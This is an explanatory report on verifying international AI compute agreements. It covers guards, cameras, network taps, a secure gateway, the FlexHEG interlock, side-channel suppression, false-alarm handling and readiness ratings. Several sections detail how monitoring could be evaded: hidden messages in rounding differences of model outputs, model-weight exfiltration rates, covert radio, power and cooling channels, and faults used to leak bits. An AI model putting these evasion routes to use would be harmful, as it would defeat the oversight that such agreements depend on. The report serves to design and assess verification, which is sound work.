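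The IAEA monitors the inside of nuclear facilities with more than a thousand cameras, many of which run for months with no inspector present. The cameras have tamper-evident housings and sign their images, which inspectors compare with the operator's records. A few minutes can pass between pictures, because moving a heavy container of spent nuclear fuel takes much longer. A technician can pull a board out of a compute tray in seconds, so cameras in a data centre would have to record almost continuously.

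Nuclear material is also easier to recognise after someone has moved it, because it gives off measurable radiation, while an altered chip may look and behave like a normal one. And fuel moves on a schedule that inspectors know in advance, whereas GPUs fail at unpredictable times.

Cameras also work only as long as the host allows them. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges the country was making. A state that wanted to leave an AI agreement could do the same, although the verifier would at least know the monitoring had stopped.

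### Can technology replace the guards?

MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements recommends inspections and cameras partly because states could start using them almost immediately. Chips that report their own location or activity could reduce the need for people on site, but they would first need better protection against tampering. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first, and ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. They hope that better security inside the chips will later allow fewer inspections.

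Cankaya's plan also relies on guards and cameras, for much the same reason as the others. Every remote check described so far can fail if someone has enough time alone with the hardware, and nobody has shown that an enclosure can withstand tampering by a determined state.

Baker and colleagues are less convinced that cameras should be so central. They list cameras as a supplement because cameras can't verify compliance on their own. But they also rely on cameras to protect power meters and other monitoring devices, so their approach still needs physical monitoring, and the disagreement is mainly about how much else an agreement needs.

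Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, so four posts would need about 20. At $150,000 per person, they would cost perhaps $3 million a year. The GPUs in a 40,000-GPU data centre would cost $1.2 billion at $30,000 each, about 400 times the guards' yearly cost. Meters could be more expensive than guards, because Baker and colleagues think precise accounting might need one for every AI chip, or millions in total. One per rack would be far cheaper but less accurate.

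Intrusiveness is a harder problem. Foreign guards could try to recruit the owner's staff, and cameras could record screens, equipment layouts and working habits. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors near some of their most sensitive sites, and even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. A private company may be less willing, particularly if it has little to gain from the agreement.

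Some of the sensors could also leak secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite research that recovered details of an AI model's design from a GPU's magnetic emissions. Total energy over an hour reveals very little about a model but is a weak check on hidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp used rapid changes in power, mostly at frequencies below 20 kilohertz, to recognise training, and a verifier could misuse such a detailed record. The owner could insist that only the result of the analysis leaves the building, but both parties would then have to trust the computer that does the analysis.

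## Can monitoring the data links make up for untrusted chips?

The data entering and leaving a machine reveal much more about its work than its power use does. A cheater also has to move data, because a secretly trained model is useless to its owner until the model or its answers leave the building. Cankaya doubts that rival states can ever trust the same processor and therefore treats the AI chips as black boxes. The verifier makes sure that all their communication passes through a few monitored cables, then checks whether the declared work explains everything that came out.

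If monitoring the data links works, hardware trojans and altered firmware matter much less. A compromised chip could still do forbidden work, but its results would appear in the monitored traffic as data that no declared job had produced.

### At the edge of the building or deep inside

An AI data centre exchanges little data with the outside world. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that 256 H100 GPUs running a chatbot would send about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. With the standard packaging around each token, that comes to about 0.77 gigabits per second, which an ordinary network card can handle. A single H100 can exchange data with neighbouring GPUs at more than 9,000 times that rate.

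Tapping the links at the edge of the data centre is cheap. Even if a site with 200,000 GPUs sent out 100 times as much traffic as Cankaya expects, the tap hardware would cost about $885,000, roughly 0.01% of the site's price. Taps on the internal links would cost around 0.2 to 1.5% of the site's price, and on the fastest links they could record only random samples.

Internal taps are also hard to build for copper cables, which connect the 72 GPUs in each of NVIDIA's current racks. A simple splitter can divide the light in an optical fibre, but nothing equally simple exists for copper. Copying traffic on the copper cables would need help from the makers of the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture the equipment. Taps at the edge are meant to stop the owner from getting a model or its answers out. They don't reveal the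 computing itself, so the owner could still train a model in secret.

A simpler option is to limit how fast data can move. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that such limits depend only on the amount and rate of communication, while taps usually collect its content. Limits reveal less of the prover's business than a tap would, but the verifier also learns much less about what the chips did. Anthropic already limits outgoing data to protect its models from theft.

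### One request, from arrival to audit

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. In the design that Cankaya wrote for MIRI, the request arrives over optical fibre, and a splitter sends part of the light, carrying a copy of the request, to the verifier's tap and the rest to the GPUs. The summary leaves by the same route, and the tap receives a copy of that too. The tap divides the stream into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and computes a hash of each group. It can't detect where a request begins or ends, so one group might contain the end of the summary, part of another customer's answer and a technician's login.

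The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the original data and a list of which hashes belong to which request. Each hash is a cryptographic commitment. The verifier can't work out the data from it, and the prover can't later substitute different data, because that would produce a different hash.

The hash keeps the contract secret only if it covers enough text. If each hash covered a single token, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the verifier could work out which token was sent. A language model typically chooses from about 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could compute every possible hash in advance and look up the match. Longer passages are much harder to guess. If 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, a passage of $n$ tokens has $1{,}000^n$ possible versions. A specialised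 chip could try about $5 \times 10^{20}$ versions in a month, which is enough to cover every six-token passage but not every seven-token one. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing about 100 packets together.

Weeks later, the verifier might pick the hash of the summary at random. The prover must then send the original data, the model and the settings it used to a guarded facility inside the data centre. The facility contains at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks that the data match the hash, reruns the model on the request and compares the new summary with the recorded one. It then checks whether the agreement allows that model and that use. The contract never leaves the facility, and a short verdict is released only if the clusters agree.

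Running a large model takes a powerful AI chip, and powerful AI chips are hard to secure. Cankaya proposes pairing each one with a much simpler device that gives it instructions and checks its output. The simpler device withholds the recorded summary from the AI chip, so a compromised chip has to do the calculation to pass the check and can't repeat the expected answer.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for inspecting devices. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all requests broke the rules. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to anticipate tests that don't exist yet.

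Monitoring the data links requires the prover to store a great deal of data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs could send out up to 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to hold that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The actual amount of data should be much smaller, because the estimate includes all the repetitive packaging around each token. Privacy law may be a bigger problem, since the prover would have to keep its customers' conversations for as long as the agreement required.

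Cankaya hopes that zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing it, could eventually replace the guarded facility. In one test, an A100 GPU took about 13 minutes to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, three GPUs could prove about 300 requests a day, which is enough for useful random checks. But the proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips work with rounded fractions, so their results don't yet match exactly.

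### How each side checks the other's devices

The tap belongs to the verifier and handles the prover's most sensitive data, so the prover needs to know exactly what it sends out. A second splitter, on the cable that carries the hashes away, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover computes the same hashes from its own data and checks that they match the copy. If the tap tried to send part of a customer's contract, the prover would see data that didn't match the expected hashes.

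The comparison covers only the bits, but light can also carry information in its timing or colour. The prover therefore installs a device that converts the light into an electrical signal and sends the same bits onward with a new laser, at times the prover chooses, which removes anything hidden in the original light. Because this device could change the hashes without the verifier knowing, another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the tap, which compares the copy with what it sent.

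The cable that carries the verifier's challenges into the guarded facility would be a data diode (a one-way link). Cankaya suggests putting only a laser at the verifier's end and only a light detector at the other. The prover can also attach splitters to watch for light travelling backwards.

The prover might also hide messages in the customer traffic itself. Every packet has a header with addresses and other details, and some of its fields can take almost any value. Cankaya and colleagues designed a Secure Gateway Device to remove this freedom. One part of it, called an active warden, overwrites those fields and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields need unpredictable numbers to keep out hackers, and whoever chose those numbers could use them to send messages. The two parties therefore generate them together:

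$$r = a \oplus b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are strings of bits, one from the prover's device and one from the verifier's. The symbol $\oplus$ means that each bit of $r$ is 1 where $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 where they match. Each device commits to its string before either reveals it, so neither can choose its string based on the other's. The result $r$ is random as long as at least one device is honest.

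Cankaya and colleagues have tested this only in a software simulation, which processed about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs could send out data at about 8,000 times that rate. Existing technology suggests that hardware could close the gap. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden for links of 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses 60 specialised devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. But the Rice warden was designed for a single owner who trusts it, and nobody has built one for two rivals.

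Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The complete system needs much more work. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a hashing tap, cites an assessment by the hardware firm Amodo Design that lists 17 engineering projects the approach needs, only four of which were active.

### Messages hidden in the answers

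The largest known gap in the Secure Gateway Device is in the text that the AI sends to customers. AI chips round the results of their calculations, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can vary between runs. Running the same request twice may give slightly different answers, so the verifier has to accept small differences. A dishonest owner could encode information in those differences.

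Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. With 200,000 busy GPUs producing 400 million tokens per second, that could add up to 40 megabits of hidden data per second. In that worst case, an owner could get a one-terabyte model out of the building in less than three days. The other channels through the gateway are far smaller. Faked hardware failures, for example, could carry only about a kilobit per day.

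The best remedy would be to make the calculation exactly repeatable. Cankaya argues that the prover would need to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters, and DeepSeek has released software that makes one of its largest models repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. These results are encouraging, but a treaty would need the method to work for every large model the prover runs.

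*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related test in which the prover has to show that a permitted calculation predicts a randomly chosen output well. A token predicted with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of unexplained information, so a probability of 93% leaves about 0.1 bits unexplained, and 99.9% leaves about 0.0014. The verifier could therefore limit hidden information without requiring every output to match exactly.

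### A checkpoint beside the chip

Petrie and Aarne would put the checkpoint much closer to the AI chip, inside the enclosure that holds their guarantee processor. Their design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts an "interlock" on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the chip. The guarantee processor checks both against the agreed rules. It can then sign a certificate that the work complied, without sending the verifier any of the data.

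Like the edge taps, the interlock treats the AI chip as a black box, but it can also block forbidden work before it happens. For example, developers might declare each calculation in advance, and the guarantee processor would check the work against the declaration. The processor would accept new rules only if enough of the designated parties had approved them.

The closer the interlock is to the chip, the more data it has to handle. Each second, an H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes with its own memory, up to 900 gigabytes with neighbouring GPUs and up to 128 gigabytes over its connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest building the interlock into the network card, which already handles up to 100 gigabytes per second and which another manufacturer can replace. They estimate that encrypting the network traffic would take the equivalent of only about 0.5% of the chip's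 computing power. But a network card would miss traffic on the copper links between the GPUs in a rack unless it could also read the GPUs' memory.

The table compares the three designs.

| | MIRI's full audit design | Secure Gateway Device | FlexHEG interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Edge of a group of racks or a data centre, plus a guarded facility | Usually the edge of the data centre | Beside the AI chip, inside a secure enclosure |
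| Task | Record the traffic and recompute a random sample | Remove hidden messages and hash the traffic | Check data and instructions as they pass |
| Trust in processors | Each side trusts its own | Each side trusts its own | Both sides must trust the guarantee processor |
| Can it block forbidden work? | No, it detects it afterwards | No, but it limits what can leave | Yes |
| Stage reached | Working paper | Software simulation | Design, with a related prototype that measures power |

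The interlock offers stronger control than the MIRI design, but it depends on a jointly trusted processor and an enclosure that can withstand attack by a state, and nobody has yet demonstrated either. The MIRI design needs neither because it monitors a much larger space, but all the walls, pipes and power cables around that space could also carry data.

### Paths that bypass the taps

A tap is useless if the owner can send data around it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how inspectors could stop this. Besides people carrying storage drives, it considers radio and light, sound, and electrical signals in power cables or cooling water. It relies on a general limit on communication, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

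$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the maximum number of bits per second, $B$ is the range of frequencies available, and $S$ and $N$ are the strengths of the signal and the noise. The verifier can reduce $C$ by weakening the signal with shielding and filters, or by adding noise with a jammer. Limiting a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second would require noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

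Some shielded enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies. Matching that would be difficult around AI racks, which need large openings for power, air and coolant. MIRI therefore combines cheaper metal walls with jammers and sensors. The jammer can pause without warning while a sensor checks for forbidden signals. Alternatively, the sensor can subtract a known jamming pattern from what it receives. Researchers have done this with ordinary radios, reducing the jamming noise by a factor of about 8,000.

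| Possible path | Proposed defences |
|---|---|
| Radio | Metal enclosure around eight racks, metal sheets between racks, jammers, sensors |
| Power cables | Filters that block fast signals, plus added noise |
| Optical fibre | Receiving and re-sending all light at the boundary, inspection for hidden fibres |
| Sound and vibration | Metal walls, gaps between racks, vibration-absorbing mounts, sensors |
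| Cooling water and pipes | Electrical grounding, and a transparent tank in which the water falls through air |
| Tunnels under the floor | Glass plates under the racks that shatter if someone drills through them |
| People carrying data | Guards, cameras, access controls, surprise inspections |

The inspections would range from quick checks to complete dismantling. To test an enclosure, an inspector could switch on a jammer inside it and measure how much of its signal leaks out. Inspectors could check most groups of racks this way. Opening servers to look for hidden transmitters takes longer, and completely dismantling ten racks could destroy about $40 million of equipment.

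### How much leakage is harmless?

MIRI would tolerate leaks of a few thousand bits per second, because blocking every bit would be far more expensive. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak. That seems slow enough to protect against someone secretly removing a large model.

The limit is much less reassuring for text, because the same 5,000 bits per second could carry about 54 megabytes a day, or roughly nine million words. A hidden model running in the building could still send out research results or answers to questions. Cankaya and colleagues also see the main remaining risk as secret computing combined with very small messages. They would look for the computing itself with internal taps and checks on how busy the chips are.

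The total could also be larger if the limit applied separately to each group of racks. A data centre with 40,000 GPUs would have about 70 groups of eight racks. If each group leaked 5,000 bits per second, the owner could smuggle out the 70-billion-parameter model in less than three weeks. But they would need a hidden transmitter in every group, which would give inspectors many more chances to find one.

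MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. For 70 such groups, the total would be $2.5 million to $10.5 million. The estimate assumes mass production and leaves out the cost of guards and dismantled hardware. It is based on three weeks of research, without a prototype, and the price of power filters is especially uncertain because manufacturers now make most of them by hand to order. Total spending could therefore be well above the estimate, but even several times as much would be small compared with the cost of the GPUs.

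### What still needs guarding

In Cankaya's plan, guards and sensors would continuously monitor the perimeter and the cables to the taps, check for unusual radio signals or sounds, and track who enters and which devices they touch. Inspectors would examine random samples of the splitters, one-way links and seals. They would also test the sensors and confirm who made each processor, but neither side would have to dissect the other's chips.

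The guarded facility needs the strictest protection, because the verifier's computers there process the prover's models and customer data. Even a few leaked bits could matter, for instance if they were part of a secret key. But the facility might fill only three racks, so guarding it closely would be much easier than guarding a whole data centre. Cankaya hasn't yet worked out how the parties would install the equipment or power it securely.

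The chips' own security features could interfere with monitoring. Auditors can check encrypted traffic if the prover keeps the keys and provides them during an audit. But confidential computing can lock the keys inside the processor, where even the owner can't reach them. Cankaya expects this kind of encryption to become more common inside data centres. An agreement might have to require the prover to turn it off or use a version that permits audits.

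Link monitoring could greatly reduce the need to trust AI chips, especially if the main concern is a large model being transferred out of the data centre. The verifier would no longer depend on the chips' reports about themselves, and the prover wouldn't have to reveal the chips' designs. Each side would still need processors of its own that it trusts. The method also can't find a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about, so it has to be combined with tracking where the chips are.

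Monitoring the data links depends even more on physical security than ordinary inspections do. An inspector who opens a GPU tray can find an altered part even if the guards have been careless, but a tap on a data link can't record data that someone carries out on a storage drive. A country that won't accept foreign guards or reliable cameras in its data centres would gain little from installing the taps.

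## What happens when a check fails?

Seals, sensors and taps will all raise alarms when nobody has cheated. A passing trolley can tear a seal, a dead battery can disable a sensor, and a faulty memory chip can change the data behind a hash. Cheating can cause the same alarms. An alarm therefore shows that something is wrong but not whether the cause is cheating, a fault or a repair, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem.

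If a verifier always accepts "equipment failure" as an explanation, cheaters have a ready excuse and the risk of discovery deters them little. But if it treats every alarm as a violation, it will accuse honest owners until the agreement collapses. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

### How often honest machines break

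Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions, or about nine a day on 16,000 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would have about 54 a day. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 of the interruptions as unexpected. The other 47 were planned, some of them for firmware upgrades. A firmware upgrade would also make an attestation check fail if the verifier hadn't yet approved the new version.

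Newer estimates are similar. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a training run on 504 GPUs, cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for a 100,000-GPU cluster, or 48 a day. Most of these failures wouldn't set off a tamper alarm themselves, but the repairs that follow might. Slow connections could also make an untampered machine answer a timed memory challenge too late. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, reports that slowdowns caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average.

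Many faults have no obvious cause. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) separates explicit failures, where error messages point to a particular machine, from implicit ones, such as a job that hangs or a chip that produces wrong numbers without an error message. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's system detected 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months, so in about 13% of cases even the owner had no clear sign of the cause at first.

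Some faults could look like hidden work. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a field study of 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs, found that errors in communicating with the power management unit can leave a GPU unable to change its clock speed. Clock speed affects the energy each calculation needs, so such a GPU might fail a power check while doing only its declared work.

Repeated alarms from one machine can come from faulty hardware, so they don't prove cheating. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster failures, draws on earlier work showing that a small share of servers causes most systematic failures. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says that machines that have failed before are more likely to fail again, even after repair, so BlueLM's engineers exclude them from large training runs. An agreement could similarly require owners to retire any machine after three unexplained alarms, which would stop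 them from blaming alarms on the same faulty machine indefinitely.

### Twenty-seven false alarms a day

Suppose 100,000 GPUs each have their own enclosure, and each enclosure gives only one false alarm every ten years. Together, the enclosures would give 10,000 false alarms a year, or about 27 a day.

Suppose the owner secretly opens 400 of the enclosures during the year, and every one of them raises an alarm. The verifier receives 10,400 alarms, so any one of them has less than a 4% chance of coming from an actual opening. If the owner opened all 400 in one week, the daily count would jump from 27 to about 84. Counting alarms therefore forces a cheater to work slowly, but it can't reliably detect tampering that is spread over the year.

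Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what typically causes false alarms. A one-year trial of 1,000 enclosures would produce about 100 false alarms. With that many, the normal rate could be estimated only to within about 20%, which is far too imprecise to detect a 4% increase.

Other checks have the same problem. Ansari found no published study that measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Gargiulo and Kulp achieved 97% accuracy, but even at that rate, a verifier that classified 10,000 trays once a day would get about 300 wrong each day.

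A second sensor would help a great deal. If both sensors have the same false-alarm rate and fail independently, the expected number of times a year that both go off in the same enclosure within an hour of each other is

$$2N\lambda^2 t = 2 \times 100{,}000 \times 0.1^2 \times \frac{1}{8{,}760} \approx 0.23$$

Here $N$ is the number of enclosures, $\lambda$ is each sensor's false alarms per year, and $t$ is one hour as a fraction of a year. This gives about one double alarm every four years. However, a power cut or an overheated hall could set off both sensors, and an attacker who silenced one would have to explain only a single alarm. So the verifier should still follow up single alarms, but it can begin with a quick check of the records.

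### Investigating an alarm

If an enclosure around a tray reports that its mesh has changed, the first step is to preserve the evidence. The owner disconnects the tray's data links but leaves the power on, because switching it off would erase the memory. Nobody touches the tray until both parties are present, and both save copies of the relevant logs.

Baker and colleagues suggest first asking the owner for clarification. The owner might reply that a cooling pump failed at 3:05 and the heat distorted the mesh. The verifier can test this against records the owner doesn't control. If the explanation is true, other trays on the same cooling loop should also have warmed up, and the camera should show an empty aisle.

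If the records don't settle the matter, the two parties open the enclosure together. They look for holes or repairs in the mesh, compare the parts with the agreed record and send the enclosure to a laboratory if necessary.

If the verifier finds a small, unexplained hole in an enclosure, Baker and colleagues would have it temporarily check more of the chips, sites or employees involved. It could examine other trays that the same technician had handled, as well as enclosures from the same production batch. Similar holes in unused enclosures from that batch would suggest a manufacturing defect. The IAEA sometimes responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a nuclear facility's whole inventory, which it describes as time-consuming and costly. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in the expense, because it gives owners a reason to avoid careless mistakes.

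The next step is for the owner to disclose more. Compliance tests might normally reveal only whether the owner passed, but the parties could agree to release more detail or let people examine the records directly. Baker and colleagues would have the owner's own employees examine them first, and would let the verifier read the owner's code only if the investigation escalated that far. Even a few kilobytes of disclosed data might reveal an algorithm or some training data. A verifier that wanted such secrets would have a reason to exaggerate its suspicions, so the agreement should specify what evidence justifies each step.

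If the parties still disagree, they could refer the dispute to a permanent commission. Baker and colleagues quote a 1985 arms control study by Krass, which recommended a body of highly qualified experts to deal "promptly and objectively" with ambiguities, misunderstandings and technical violations. An owner that refuses to cooperate is easier to handle. In nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a refusal hides a violation, and an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

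The chips might go on doing forbidden work during the dispute. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the verifier demand that the owner turn off some or all of its AI clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a similar rule, under which the owner switches off any hardware that inspectors can't verify, and the inspectors keep checking that it stays off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what a running chip is doing. Switching off one tray costs little, but at $2 per GPU-hour, idling a 40,000-GPU data centre would cost about $1.9 million a day.

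### When nobody finds the cause

Cankaya wants the procedure to end by attributing every incident to either technical error or malice. That seems unrealistic, since even the owners cannot explain many faults. An agreement also needs a rule for cases that remain unexplained.

Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty, or imposing the full penalty with some probability. This would deter a state from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones, but it would also punish honest owners for bad luck.

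A limit on unexplained cases might be fairer. If investigators normally failed to explain 1% of the 10,000 false alarms, an honest owner would have about 100 unexplained cases a year. With a limit of 130, that owner would exceed the limit by chance less than once in 500 years, while a cheater could tamper with only about 30 GPUs a year. Even if the limit had to be 200 because the normal rate was uncertain, the cheater could tamper with only about 100 GPUs a year, far fewer than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3. But the limit works only if the cheater can't pass off its tampering as something innocent, most easily as a repair.

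### Supervising repairs

*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. At those rates, technicians would open about 7 to 17 of the 10,000 trays in a 40,000-GPU data centre each day. Petrie and Aarne recommend structured access rules so that nobody can use maintenance to disguise tampering. If each repair took an hour, one supervisor on duty at all times could watch them all.

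The owner would report the fault before anyone opened the tray, and the supervisor would check that the machine had really failed. The replacement would come from a store of spare parts that both parties had sealed after inspecting a random sample. Otherwise, a technician could bring in an altered part and install it in full view of the supervisor. Both parties would then update the record, cancel the old part's keys, test the tray and reseal it.

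An owner could report a working GPU as broken and use it elsewhere. The parties should therefore also jointly test any chip reported as failed, then lock it away until they destroy it or send it for repair. If it goes to the vendor, they should seal the crate and treat the chip as a new one when it returns, since someone could have altered it in the meantime.

A broken chip may still hold secret keys but no longer respond to a command to erase them, so the prover has its own reason to handle it carefully. Destroying the chip on site would protect the keys and satisfy the verifier, but the owner could no longer have it repaired.

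### When an audit doesn't match

Cankaya distinguishes three ways an audit of the data links can fail. If the prover can't produce data that match a recorded hash, the prover fails the audit outright. This strict rule seems reasonable, even though a broken disk could be to blame, because the prover can keep spare copies. If the data match but rerunning the model gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work or the settings, or there may have been a technical problem. If the computers in the guarded facility disagree, they release nothing, and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

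Baker and colleagues suggest repeating calculations that produce large discrepancies. They cite one study that found at most about one random memory error per billion hours of a device's operation, and another that found at most about 30. At the higher rate, 100,000 devices would have one error about every two weeks. Repeating a calculation will reveal an error made during the audit, but if the error happened in the original run, the recorded answer is wrong and the mismatch will appear every time. Investigators would then have to test the original GPU and audit more of its work. If it also makes mistakes on calculations with known answers, a fault is the more likely explanation.

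Exactly repeatable calculations would remove many innocent mismatches. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that two widely used programs for running models can already repeat calculations exactly, without slower settings, if the right records are kept.

### Faults that carry messages

The verifier could also cause faults deliberately to steal information. Its computer in the guarded facility handles the prover's secrets. That computer can block a verdict by giving a wrong answer, and the verifier outside will notice that the verdict is missing. Cankaya notes that each such fault can leak one bit and proposes an agreed limit on faults, with an investigation if the verifier's device exceeds it.

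The limit has to be stricter than one bit per fault suggests, because it also matters which audits fail. If the verifier sees the results of 3,000 audits one by one and its device may fail in five of them, the pattern of failures can carry about

$$\log_2 \binom{3000}{5} \approx 51 \text{ bits}$$

If this much leakage were allowed each year, a 256-bit secret key would leak in about five years. Releasing only the total number of failures would reduce the leak to less than three bits a year, but the verifier would have to wait longer to learn that something was wrong.

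The prover could also misuse faults by making its own computer disagree whenever an audit was about to expose a violation. A third party's computer would help investigators see which side was responsible.

### Chips disabled by mistake

An enclosure that erases keys or destroys a chip acts before anyone can investigate the alarm. If each of the 10,000 false alarms a year destroyed a $30,000 GPU, the owner would lose $300 million a year, or a tenth of its chips. Petrie and Aarne guess that safeguards would become a significant burden if they added more than about 1 to 2% to costs in typical cases, or 5% if regulations required them. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce the accidental losses to about one GPU every four years, unless a single event set off both sensors in many enclosures.

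A saboteur could cause such an event. A guard working for a rival state would only have to disturb the enclosures enough to trigger them, which is much easier than opening them unnoticed. Designers could stop the enclosures from destroying their chips whenever many raised an alarm at once, but a state that had decided to break the agreement openly could then save its chips by opening all the enclosures together.

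An agreement that requires enclosures to destroy chips, not just erase their keys, should specify who pays for chips destroyed by mistake. Compensation should cover only what the chip was still worth, because an owner that got a new chip for each one destroyed might be tempted to trigger the enclosures around its oldest chips.

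## How ready are these safeguards, and what does the law require?

Some safeguards already run in working data centres, while others exist only as circuit diagrams. Enclosures that destroy the chip inside are still experimental, so owners won't need compensation for destroyed chips soon.

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a product or functional prototype exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built. The table shows the ratings relevant to tampering, along with later developments.

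| Stage | Safeguard | Ansari's rating | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | Physical inspection | Deployable | Routine in nuclear arms control and export enforcement |
| In use | Seals and cameras | Not rated separately | Routine in nuclear facilities |
| In use | Rough power monitoring | Deployable | Data centres already meter their power |
| In use | Location checks by software | Near-term | NVIDIA's tool covers over 100,000 GPUs |
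| In use | Attestation with commercial chips | Near-term; R&D if it must resist states | On sale, but researchers with physical access have defeated it |
| Prototype | Recognising AI training from power use | Near-term | 97% accurate in one laboratory study |
| Prototype | Enclosure with a guarantee processor | Requires R&D | A power-measuring prototype; most enclosure tests used other hardware |
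| Prototype | Secure gateway for data links | Not rated | Software simulation |
| On paper | Tamper-resistant metering inside the chip | Requires R&D | Existing counters serve for debugging |
| On paper | Off-switches inside the chip | Requires R&D | Circuit design |
| On paper | Training that needs several governments' approval | Speculative | No prototype |

### Ratings that have aged

Location checking has advanced fastest. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen reference servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced a larger export-compliance programme. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that it will require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run NVIDIA's free Fleet Intelligence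 software. The software estimates a chip's location from signal delays and data that the servers report, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement.

Ansari also thought that proving what a workload had done would require R&D, partly because confidential computing didn't support workloads spread across several GPUs. NVIDIA has since extended it to a whole rack. But the 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD servers are a separate reason for a low rating, and NVIDIA's extension doesn't address them.

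Ansari's rating for physical inspection looks too generous. He bases it on a finding that periodic visits to data centres face no technological hurdles, which is probably true when inspectors only count machines and read logs. He also cites a scheme by Brundage and colleagues that ranks AI audits by how much assurance they give. Its top level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and monitoring designed to catch active deception. An agreement between rival states would need that level, which Brundage and colleagues consider "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

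Companies already sell hardware with software locks, which is a partial precedent for chips that need a licence to run. Researchers at RAND proposed that a GPU should drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, and compared this with Intel On Demand, a product that controls which features of a processor a customer can use. However, Intel's locks only have to deter customers from avoiding a fee, and few customers would send a processor to a laboratory to do that.

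This work has modest funding. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned Petrie and Aarne's work on guarantee processors. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing software that uses confidential computing to produce a credible record of how a model was trained.

### What a treaty needs most

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. The three he names are meters inside the chip, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into the hardware. Most mechanisms that are ready are forms of monitoring or administrative control, such as cloud companies' billing records.

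The mismatch arises from who can supply the evidence. A government that regulates its own companies can often rely on cloud providers to report what their customers are doing. Petrie and Aarne point out that rival states may have no intermediary they would all trust with such a close view of their AI programmes. Without one, the evidence has to come from the hardware, and it has to remain reliable even if the owner uses a state's resources to tamper with the chips.

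An agreement that relied on chips' built-in safeguards from the first day would fail, because those safeguards are not ready. This matters less for the plans of Cankaya and of Scher and colleagues, which start with guards, cameras and inspectors. Those plans still need some new equipment, but a state could admit inspectors while engineers finished it.

### How long protected chips would take to matter

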